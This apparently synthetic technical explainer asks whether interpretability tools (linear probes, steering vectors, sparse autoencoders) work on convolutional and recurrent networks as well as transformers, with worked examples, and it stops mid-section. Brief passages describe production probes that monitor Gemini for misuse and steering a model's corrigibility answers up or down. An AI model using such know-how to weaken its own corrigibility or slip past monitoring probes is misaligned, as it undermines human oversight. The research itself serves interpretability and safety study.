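# Do probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work beyond transformer residual streams?

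## Probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and the networks they are applied to

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are tools from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. All three work on activations. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's activation for that input. A probe reads a concept from the activation, a steering vector changes the activation, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into parts.

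Researchers developed most current versions of these tools on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, but the underlying ideas are older. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jeffrey Elman analysed the hidden states of a small recurrent network in 1991, and that work on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. The review lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

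The question matters in practice because companies now rely on such tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In one test, a probe that passed only its uncertain cases to a second language model did better than that model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Such monitoring may or may not carry over if future systems use another architecture. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) take that possibility seriously in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, because newer recurrent language models perform as well as transformers of equal size.

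### The three tools

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation:

score(h) = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive score means yes. To train the probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs with known concept labels, records h at one layer, and fits w and b to predict the labels without changing the network. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Text has one activation per token (a word or piece of a word), so a probe for a whole prompt also needs a rule for combining them. The simplest rule Kramár and colleagues tested is to take the average.

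A steering vector is a difference between two averages:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

During a later run, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), computed v as the difference in activations between two prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the answer letter that showed a behaviour and the other with the letter that showed its opposite.

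In their tests, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 on 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by humans). Adding the vector with α = 1 raised this to 0.83, and α = −1 lowered it to 0.45. The corresponding probability for sycophancy changed little, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with α = 1 and 0.56 with α = −1. Larger multipliers reduced the quality of the text. Adding almost any large enough vector changes a network's output, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as a control.

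A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
- training loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z is usually much longer than h, and each entry measures how strongly one feature is present. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. In the loss, the squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z, pushes most of them to zero. After training, someone inspects the inputs that activate each feature and tries to name it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method using only unlabelled activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues,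 2026) reports that dictionaries have since grown to 16 million features for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The dictionary is larger than the activation because a network may store more concepts than it has dimensions, which is known as superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example with three concept directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If all three concepts are equally present, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and no decoder can recover them. The scheme works as long as few concepts occur together, an assumption built into the sparsity penalty.

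### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation and the concept is "this text is in French". Two French texts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two English texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4), with mean (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference:

v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1)

The same vector can serve as a probe's weights, though logistic regression would usually give somewhat different ones. Setting b = −5 makes the score zero halfway between the two means. A new activation h = (2, 3) then scores 3·2 − 1·3 − 5 = −2, so the probe classifies it as English.

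Adding v with α = 1 changes the activation to (5, 2). Its score is now 15 − 2 − 5 = 8, which counts as French. The score rises by 10, which is α times the squared length of v, so the increase would be the same for any starting activation. For the original activation, α = 0.2 gives a score of exactly zero.

These calculations don't involve the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer uses only the combination h₁ + 3h₂. This equals 2 + 9 = 11 before steering and 5 + 6 = 11 after, so steering flips the probe's classification without changing the network's output.

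### The linear representation hypothesis

All three tools assume that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak and a strong version in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak version is that some or many of the concepts a network uses are directions, and the strong version is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported but the strong version much more speculative, because finding many concepts that are directions is little evidence about the concepts nobody has found.

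If the strong form is a claim about every concept, it already has counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports small recurrent networks that mark a token's place in a sequence by magnitude instead of direction.

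The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Whenever a concept turns out not to be a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some" concepts the claim covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a set of inputs. The choice of concept can change the result considerably. In a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached 99% accuracy for "mine" and "yours" discs but only 62 to 75% for "black" and "white" discs. The lower figures had looked like evidence against a linear representation.

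Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* splits the hypothesis differently, into linear representation, which means that the activation is a sum of concept directions, and linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries can recover each concept. An activation can have the first property without the second. For example, a single number might store one rare concept as +1 and another as −1. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues calculate that no linear decoder can explain more than half of the variance of either. In such a case, a linear probe could score poorly on a concept that an SAE would find.

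None of the tools requires the strong form. A probe needs only one concept to be linearly accessible at one layer. An SAE needs more, because it has to represent the whole activation as a sparse combination of directions. Smith argues that SAEs can still be useful if the strong form is false, though they probably need some combination of the weak form and superposition to be true. Proposed explanations for why networks would store concepts as directions range from the training objective to the statistics of the data.

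### Decodable and used

The example with h₁ + 3h₂ shows a gap between decodability and use that recurs throughout this literature. A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. The network uses the concept if changing its representation changes the output accordingly. Lee and colleagues treat these as logically separate claims, because decodability concerns the path from input to activation and use concerns the path from activation to output. Probes test only decodability. Testing use requires a causal intervention, which means editing the activations and checking the effect on behaviour.

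In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared what a probe could decode from a vector with how replacing that vector affected the network's answer. They trained a 12-layer transformer to count squares and rectangles in simple images. The network keeps one vector for each image patch, plus a summary vector from which it computes the final count. Huang and Chang copied vectors from the run on one image into the run on another. In the last layers, a probe could decode the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's vector had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying an object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the object was present in both. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still collecting information from the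 patches in the middle layers and has finished by the last ones. They call this explanation preliminary, and the evidence comes from one model and 20 pairs of very simple images.

Language models show a milder gap between decoding information and controlling outputs. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that category relations were linearly decodable in four models, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. The same directions varied more in how well they controlled word predictions, and in Qwen3 14B the control was often weak despite reasonable accuracy. So even if a probe's accuracy on an unfamiliar architecture can be trusted, it does not by itself show that the probe's direction can control the network's output.

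### The networks

A transformer language model keeps one vector per token. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens and a feed-forward step processes each vector separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

After the last layer, a readout (a normalisation and a linear map) turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

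A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image or a game board. In early designs such as AlexNet, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's output. Residual convolutional networks (ResNets) instead add each block's output to its input, as transformers do, although the original design applies a ReLU after each addition. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a ResNet to propose moves and evaluate positions.

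LSTMs and GRUs are older recurrent networks. They read a sequence one step at a time and carry a recurrent state of fixed size. A GRU updates its state as follows:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, u_t is new content computed from the input and the old state, and z_t is a gate with values between 0 and 1. The formula adds new content to the old at each time step, rather than at each layer, and the gate shrinks the old content whenever new content comes in.

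State-space models also carry a recurrent state, with a linear update: s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t x_t. In Mamba, the best-known example, A_t and B_t depend on the current input. The linear form lets developers train on all positions of a text in parallel, which LSTMs and GRUs do not allow. RWKV achieves a similar result with a simplified form of attention. Mamba and RWKV both connect their recurrent blocks through a residual stream, so information travels up through the layers in the stream and along the text in the state.

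A world model is a learned network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The term doesn't specify an architecture. DeepMind's MuZero uses residual convolutional blocks to predict rewards, moves and position values for imagined continuations of a game. The first three versions of Dreamer, an agent that trains on its own predictions, are built around a GRU.

| Network | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Linear readout | Language output |
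|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba, RWKV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain convolutional classifier (AlexNet) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Residual convolutional classifier (ResNet) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| LSTM or GRU (standard form) | No | Yes | Usually | If trained on text |
| AlphaZero | Yes | No | No, small nonlinear networks | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Across imagined moves | No, small nonlinear networks | No |
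| Dreamer, versions 1 to 3 | Not in the recurrent core | Yes | No, small nonlinear networks | No |

Mamba, RWKV and AlphaZero's network are not transformers, but they all have residual streams. If a tool works on one of those streams, this shows that it can work without attention, and in AlphaZero's case without language too, but not that it can work on a network without a residual stream.

Residual connections could matter, above all for steering. In a residual network, the final vector equals the layer-l activation h(l) plus everything the later layers add. If a researcher adds αv at layer l, αv remains a term in the final sum, however the later layers respond to it. (AlphaZero's extra ReLUs weaken this somewhat, since they set negative entries to zero.) In a plain network, the next layer computes a fresh vector from h(l) + αv and may shrink the addition, rotate it or wipe it out. Steering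 can still work there, but no residual connection carries the vector forward. A probe depends less on residual connections because it reads a single layer. The logit lens depends on them most, since it applies the final readout to a middle layer's activation to see what the network would predict at that point. Paulo and colleagues note that the method conceptually depends on just one feature of the transformer, its residual blocks. Plain convolutional networks, LSTMs and GRUs, Dreamer's core, and the recurrent state inside Mamba are therefore harder tests.

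## Convolutional image classifiers

In 2017, when the transformer was new, researchers were already reading concepts from AlexNet and VGG, two image classifiers without residual connections. Some looked for concepts in single units, and others looked for them in directions in activation space.

A unit is one filter in a convolutional layer. Its outputs across the image form a grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, so its output at each position is a vector of 256 numbers.

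### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, counted how many units in a layer match a concept that people have a word for. They first assembled Broden, a set of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation map.
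2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and keep the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie both in these regions and in the concept's labelled regions, and divide by the pixels that lie in either. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it is above 0.04.

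If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the lamps in the images cover 150 and the overlap is 50, the IoU for "lamp" is 50/200 = 0.25. The cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, since two equal areas need to overlap by only about 8% to reach it. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of matches but not the ranking of networks.

Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. They accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for the first layer, partly because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

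A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units match. ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. All four are convolutional, but only ResNet has residual connections. The training task also affected which detectors a network had. Versions of AlexNet that learned without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one that learned to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors.

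### Single units and directions

An earlier study reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256-number activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In this network, then, the original units were easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

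The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. A linear probe would work equally well after the rotation. If weights w read a concept from h, the weights Qw read it from the rotated activation Qh, since (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. Network dissection therefore measures whether concepts line up with units, and a low score does not mean that a layer lacks concepts. Bau and colleagues saw a similar drop when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, although the network classified images slightly better.

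Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, compared the best single unit for each concept with a learned weighted sum of all units in the layer. They worked mainly with AlexNet and also checked VGG16 and GoogLeNet, none of which has residual connections. At deciding whether an image contained a concept, the weighted sum did at least as well as the best unit for 85 to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer. At marking the concept's pixels, the figure fell from 92% in the first layer to 76% in the last. A weighted sum has many more parameters than a single unit, but they scored both on held-out images. In the image-level task, most of the concepts on which the single unit did better had very few training examples.

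Image-level accuracy stopped improving at about 50 of the 256 units for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Individual units also helped represent several concepts. For example, one responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

The two results are consistent. A single unit matches a concept better than a random direction does, but a direction fitted to the concept usually matches it better than a single unit.

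### Concept activation vectors

A fitted direction shows that a concept is decodable, but not that the network uses it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of use, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It has four steps:

1. Collect images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the normal to the classifier's boundary, in other words the weights of a linear probe.
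3. For each image of a class, such as zebra, compute how fast the class score g changes as the activation moves along v. This sensitivity is S = ∇g(h)·v.
4. Report the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

For a small example, suppose that a layer has two numbers per activation, and that striped images cluster around (5, 1) and random images around (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), and dividing by its length of 5 gives v = (0.8, −0.6). Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as g = 2·ReLU(h₁ − 1) + ReLU(h₂ − 2). Four zebra photos then give these sensitivities:

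| Activation h | Gradient of g | S |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| (4, 3) | (2, 1) | 1.0 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 1) | −0.6 |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score ignores how large the sensitivities are.

Any two sets of images produce some vector, even if neither set has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time. They kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 0.5, the value they expected from a meaningless vector.

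The method was applied to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two convolutional networks without residual connections. For zebras, "striped" was the most important concept in every case that passed the test. "Dotted" also scored highly in one GoogLeNet layer, but it failed the test.

The result is less clear-cut in other networks. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, computed zebra scores for three convolutional networks and averaged them over layers:

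| Network | Residual connections | Striped | Zigzagged | Dotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | No | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ResNet50V2 | Yes | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Stripes rank clearly first only in GoogLeNet. The method evidently doesn't need residual connections, but these networks differ in too many other ways to tell whether they weaken the result.

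Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where the correct answer was known. They printed captions on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Then they tested the networks on photos without captions. A network that still did well must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people also tried to judge whether the networks relied on the picture or the caption, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

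Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that TCAV finds only correlations. That is true of the vector, which is a probe, but the score also depends on how the output responds to the activation. In the earlier French example, the next layer used only h₁ + 3h₂, which has the gradient (1, 3). The dot product of this gradient with the vector (3, −1) is zero, so TCAV would have shown that the network does not use that direction. TCAV does not measure the effect of a larger change, because a derivative describes only very small ones.

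### Objections to concept vectors

A concept activation vector depends on which random images the researcher draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same concept could score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the vector's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Experiments on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer were consistent with this result.

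The TCAV score does not always stabilize in the same way as N grows. If an image's gradient in the example above were (3, 4), its sensitivity would be 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the slightest change in v could make it positive or negative. If a class has many such images, its score stays unstable however large N is. Wenkmann and Garreau suggest averaging several runs with fewer images each. For steering, where the vector itself matters, they recommend using one large set and a difference of means.

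Averaging cannot help if random images are the wrong contrast. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and used linear classifiers to look for 12 clinical concepts in it. The classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the contrast was random skin images, and 60 to 75% when it was images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Classifiers for irrelevant features such as rulers and dark corners reached 80 to 90%.

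A concept's measured influence on a class can also be positive at one layer and negative at another. Nicolson and colleagues scored consistency across layers from 0, when half the layers indicate a positive influence and half a negative one, to 1, when all indicate the same direction. For 16 concepts and 6 classes in a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photos, the average score was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. Inconsistency can occur even when the probes are accurate. In a network trained on synthetic shapes, probes for "cross" were over 93% accurate at every layer, yet the concept's measured influence on one class had opposite signs at two neighbouring layers.

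Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and suggest that each may represent a different aspect of a concept. A method by He and colleagues instead merges the vectors from all layers into one. For the concept "dotted" and the class "zebra" in GoogLeNet, merging cut the standard deviation between layers from 0.22 to 0.02. However, the training procedure penalises differences between the layers' scores, so the drop is weak evidence that the merged vector is more accurate. If Nicolson and colleagues are right, merging also removes some real differences in how the layers represent the concept.

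The most serious problem for steering is that one vector can contain several concepts. In another synthetic data set, Nicolson and colleagues made triangles the only red shapes. The concept "red" then scored highly for the class "striped triangles", although the network probably did not rely on colour, since it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. They say the work on chess concepts in AlphaZero is one of the studies that should have checked for this problem.

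Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found the same problem in photos of celebrities, where beards and neckties often occur together. Adding "necktie" to an image could also add a moustache. They addressed this by training all the vectors together and penalizing overlap between them. In VGG16 and ResNet18, the vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated the concepts nearly as well as before. Removing one concept then disturbed related ones less. VGG16 has no residual connections, so this kind of correction does not depend on them either.

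Kim and colleagues join a convolutional network's activations from all positions into one long vector, so a concept's direction can also encode its position in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues used only images with stripes on the left, they obtained a vector for "stripes on the left". This dependence on position can mislead, but they also used it to test whether a network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

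### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

Unlike all of these methods, an SAE does not need labelled examples. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) cites this work as evidence that SAEs can explain what convolutional networks learn, but instead builds sparse features into a convolutional network from the start.

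Much of the newer work uses vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. These networks have a residual stream, so success with them is only weak evidence that the methods work on plain convolutional networks.

Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patch activations from the residual streams of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 from images alone. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature responded most strongly to lamps. They attribute this difference to CLIP's captions. They chose such examples by inspection, so these don't show how common the difference is.

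They also tested whether features influence outputs. They encoded an activation, changed one feature, decoded the result and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the chosen feature differed. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that material from the network's map of the scene and left the other elements in place. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species.

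Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results from a broader comparison in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They trained three kinds of SAE on three vision transformers (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and three image collections, 27 combinations in all. To score a feature, they divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then guessed the feature's concept from the captions and activations for five images. Using only that guess and new captions, it predicted the feature's activations on ten other images. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A separate monosemanticity score, which doesn't use captions, is meant to measure whether a feature responds to only one concept.

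These are the averages over the nine combinations for each kind of SAE:

| SAE | Features active | Variance explained | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK (keeps only the largest activations) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three reconstruct activations well, but matching pursuit ranks first on one interpretability score and last on the other. Across all 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between either score and any other measure, so an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether people can understand its features.

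The standard SAEs are also an odd test of the method, because half their features are active, which is hardly sparse. Low autointerpretability scores may partly reflect poor captions, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. The captions do carry some information, since shuffling them reduced the score in one setup from 0.35 to about zero. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.62, but this correlation is based on 14 images and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

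## LSTM and GRU networks

An LSTM, like a GRU, adds new content to its memory at every time step. The memory is a vector called the cell, c:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ u_t

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell remains, and the input gate i_t sets how much new content u_t enters. The output gate o_t controls what the rest of the network receives: h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). If f_t stays near 1, anything added to the cell remains there, much as it would in a residual stream.

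### Reading and editing an LSTM

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then ran the network on labelled reviews, recorded the cell state after the last byte and fitted a linear probe for sentiment. When they inspected the probe's weights, they found a single unit that tracked sentiment. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all the units.

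Holding the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews made them positive or negative, respectively. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data contained over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The evidence is a set of random samples, without a measured success rate.

Radford and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's gates may explain why the concept is concentrated in one unit, since the gates multiply the cell entry by entry. In AlexNet, the next layer could undo a rotation of the activations, but in an LSTM, a concept spread over several units has to pass through several different gates. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

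*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used probes over many units, called diagnostic classifiers, to study grammar in a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer. In a sentence such as "The letters from the bank arrive", the network has to retain the plural number of "letters" despite the singular "bank". Probes on the second layer's cell identified the correct number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the network later gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, but only 65% where it did the reverse. This gap was already present when the network processed the subject.

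They therefore edited the state just after the subject, moving it slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe, this amounts to

h′ = h + η(y − p)w

where w is the probe's weights, p its predicted probability of "plural", y the correct label (1 or 0) and η = 0.5. The edit is a steering vector whose strength depends on how wrong the probe is. The network then read the rest of the sentence normally. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The test set is small, with 41 ordinary and 369 nonsense sentences, so the gains amount to about 3 and 18 sentences. The edit also requires the correct answer, which makes it a test of whether the network uses the probe's direction rather than a practical way to correct errors.

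Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe at each word position to detect whether the subject was singular or plural. The probe trained at the subject did poorly at later words, but probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked well on one another's positions. The network evidently still encoded the subject's number at those later words, but in a different form. A direction found at one time step may therefore be the wrong one to read or edit a few words later.

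### Why a push can persist, fade or grow

Unlike a vector added to a residual stream, one added to a recurrent state goes through the same update repeatedly. Suppose that the state is a single number and that each update multiplies any small deviation by λ. A push of size 1 becomes λ^k after k steps:

| λ | After 10 steps | After 175 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
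| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 5.7 |

A fading push shrinks to about 37% of its original size in τ = 1/|ln λ| steps, where τ is the time constant. This is about 9 steps for λ = 0.9 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999.

A trained network's update is not linear, so λ depends on the current state. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed studying the update around its fixed points, the states it leaves unchanged. They found these points by starting from states the network visits during its task and numerically minimising the speed at which the state changes. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it. A saddle point attracts states along most directions and repels them along a few.

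The rule s_next = tanh(2s) shows both kinds of behaviour in one dimension. It has stable fixed points near −0.96 and 0.96 and an unstable one at 0. At each step, a small deviation doubles near 0 and shrinks to about a sixth of its size near the stable points. Starting at −0.96, a push of 0.5 moves the state to −0.46, but the next values are −0.73, −0.90 and −0.95, so the effect almost vanishes within three steps. A push of 1.2 moves the state to 0.24, and the next values are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. The state then settles near 0.96, a permanent change of about 1.9.

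Sussillo and Barak found the same behaviour in a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three independent bits. Each of the eight possible memories had a stable fixed point, with saddle points between them. As they gradually strengthened an input pulse meant to flip one bit, the state moved closer to a saddle point, until one pulse carried it over to the new memory. Steering such a network would have a threshold, unlike in the French example, where the probe score increased steadily.

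If λ is close to 1 along one direction, the network can instead have a whole line of nearly fixed points, called a line attractor. The state can rest anywhere on the line, so the network can store a running total. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) found such lines in LSTMs, GRUs and two simpler recurrent designs trained to classify reviews. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The line was aligned with the readout weights. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest-fading direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. The average review had about 175 words, so few directions could carry information from start to finish.

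Their analysis also gives a condition for lasting steering. Near a fixed point, the lasting part of a push v is approximately

(ℓ·v) r

where r points along the line and ℓ, the matching left eigenvector of the update, measures how much of the push the network retains. A push along r persists. A push perpendicular to ℓ fades, however large it is, even if it changes the output at first. Giulianelli and colleagues did not look for fixed points, but their edit had effects of the lasting kind: it continued to improve the probes' accuracy at later words, and in some cases the improvement grew.

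The linear approximation predicted a single step of the LSTM with an error of about 10%, but over a whole review the errors accumulated and it classified much worse than the original network. The task is easy enough that a classifier that ignores word order reached 88.5% on IMDB, better than all four recurrent designs. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the networks mostly count positive and negative words, so the line attractor may reflect the task more than the architecture.

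Later work studied somewhat harder cases. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined a GRU on an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words. The network still had a line attractor for sentiment, and it represented the effect of "not" in directions along which activity faded. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort texts into N categories accumulate evidence in N − 1 dimensions. With three categories, for example, they accumulate it on a triangle.

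### Tokens stored by magnitude

To remember a list, a network must keep the items apart, whereas adding up sentiment requires only one number. Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. While repeating, the network received each token it had produced as its next input. The state at the end of reading had to carry all the information about the list. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of lists perfectly, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones nearly all.

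The natural guess is that each position in the list has its own group of directions, known as a linear subspace. To test it, Csordás and colleagues did the following:

1. Learn a rotation of the state and assign each rotated dimension to at most one position.
2. Run the GRU on two lists.
3. For some positions, copy the assigned dimensions from one final state into the other.
4. Let the GRU continue, and count a success only if the whole output matches the intended mixture of the two lists.

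They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Both edits failed in the smallest networks, and the way the gates closed may explain why. In a 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed abruptly at different positions, which reserved separate units for separate tokens. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually together, so each token entered the state more weakly than the one before.

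This suggested a third edit, which replaces a token at position j by adding a scaled difference:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, the same for every position, and s_j is a learned scale that mainly changes exponentially with j. The accuracies, averaged over five runs, were as follows:

| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
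|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' solution an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one token to reach the next. A toy version with two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), shows how this works. Store the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.4:

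| List | State |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.4, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.4) |
| BA | (0.4, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.4) |

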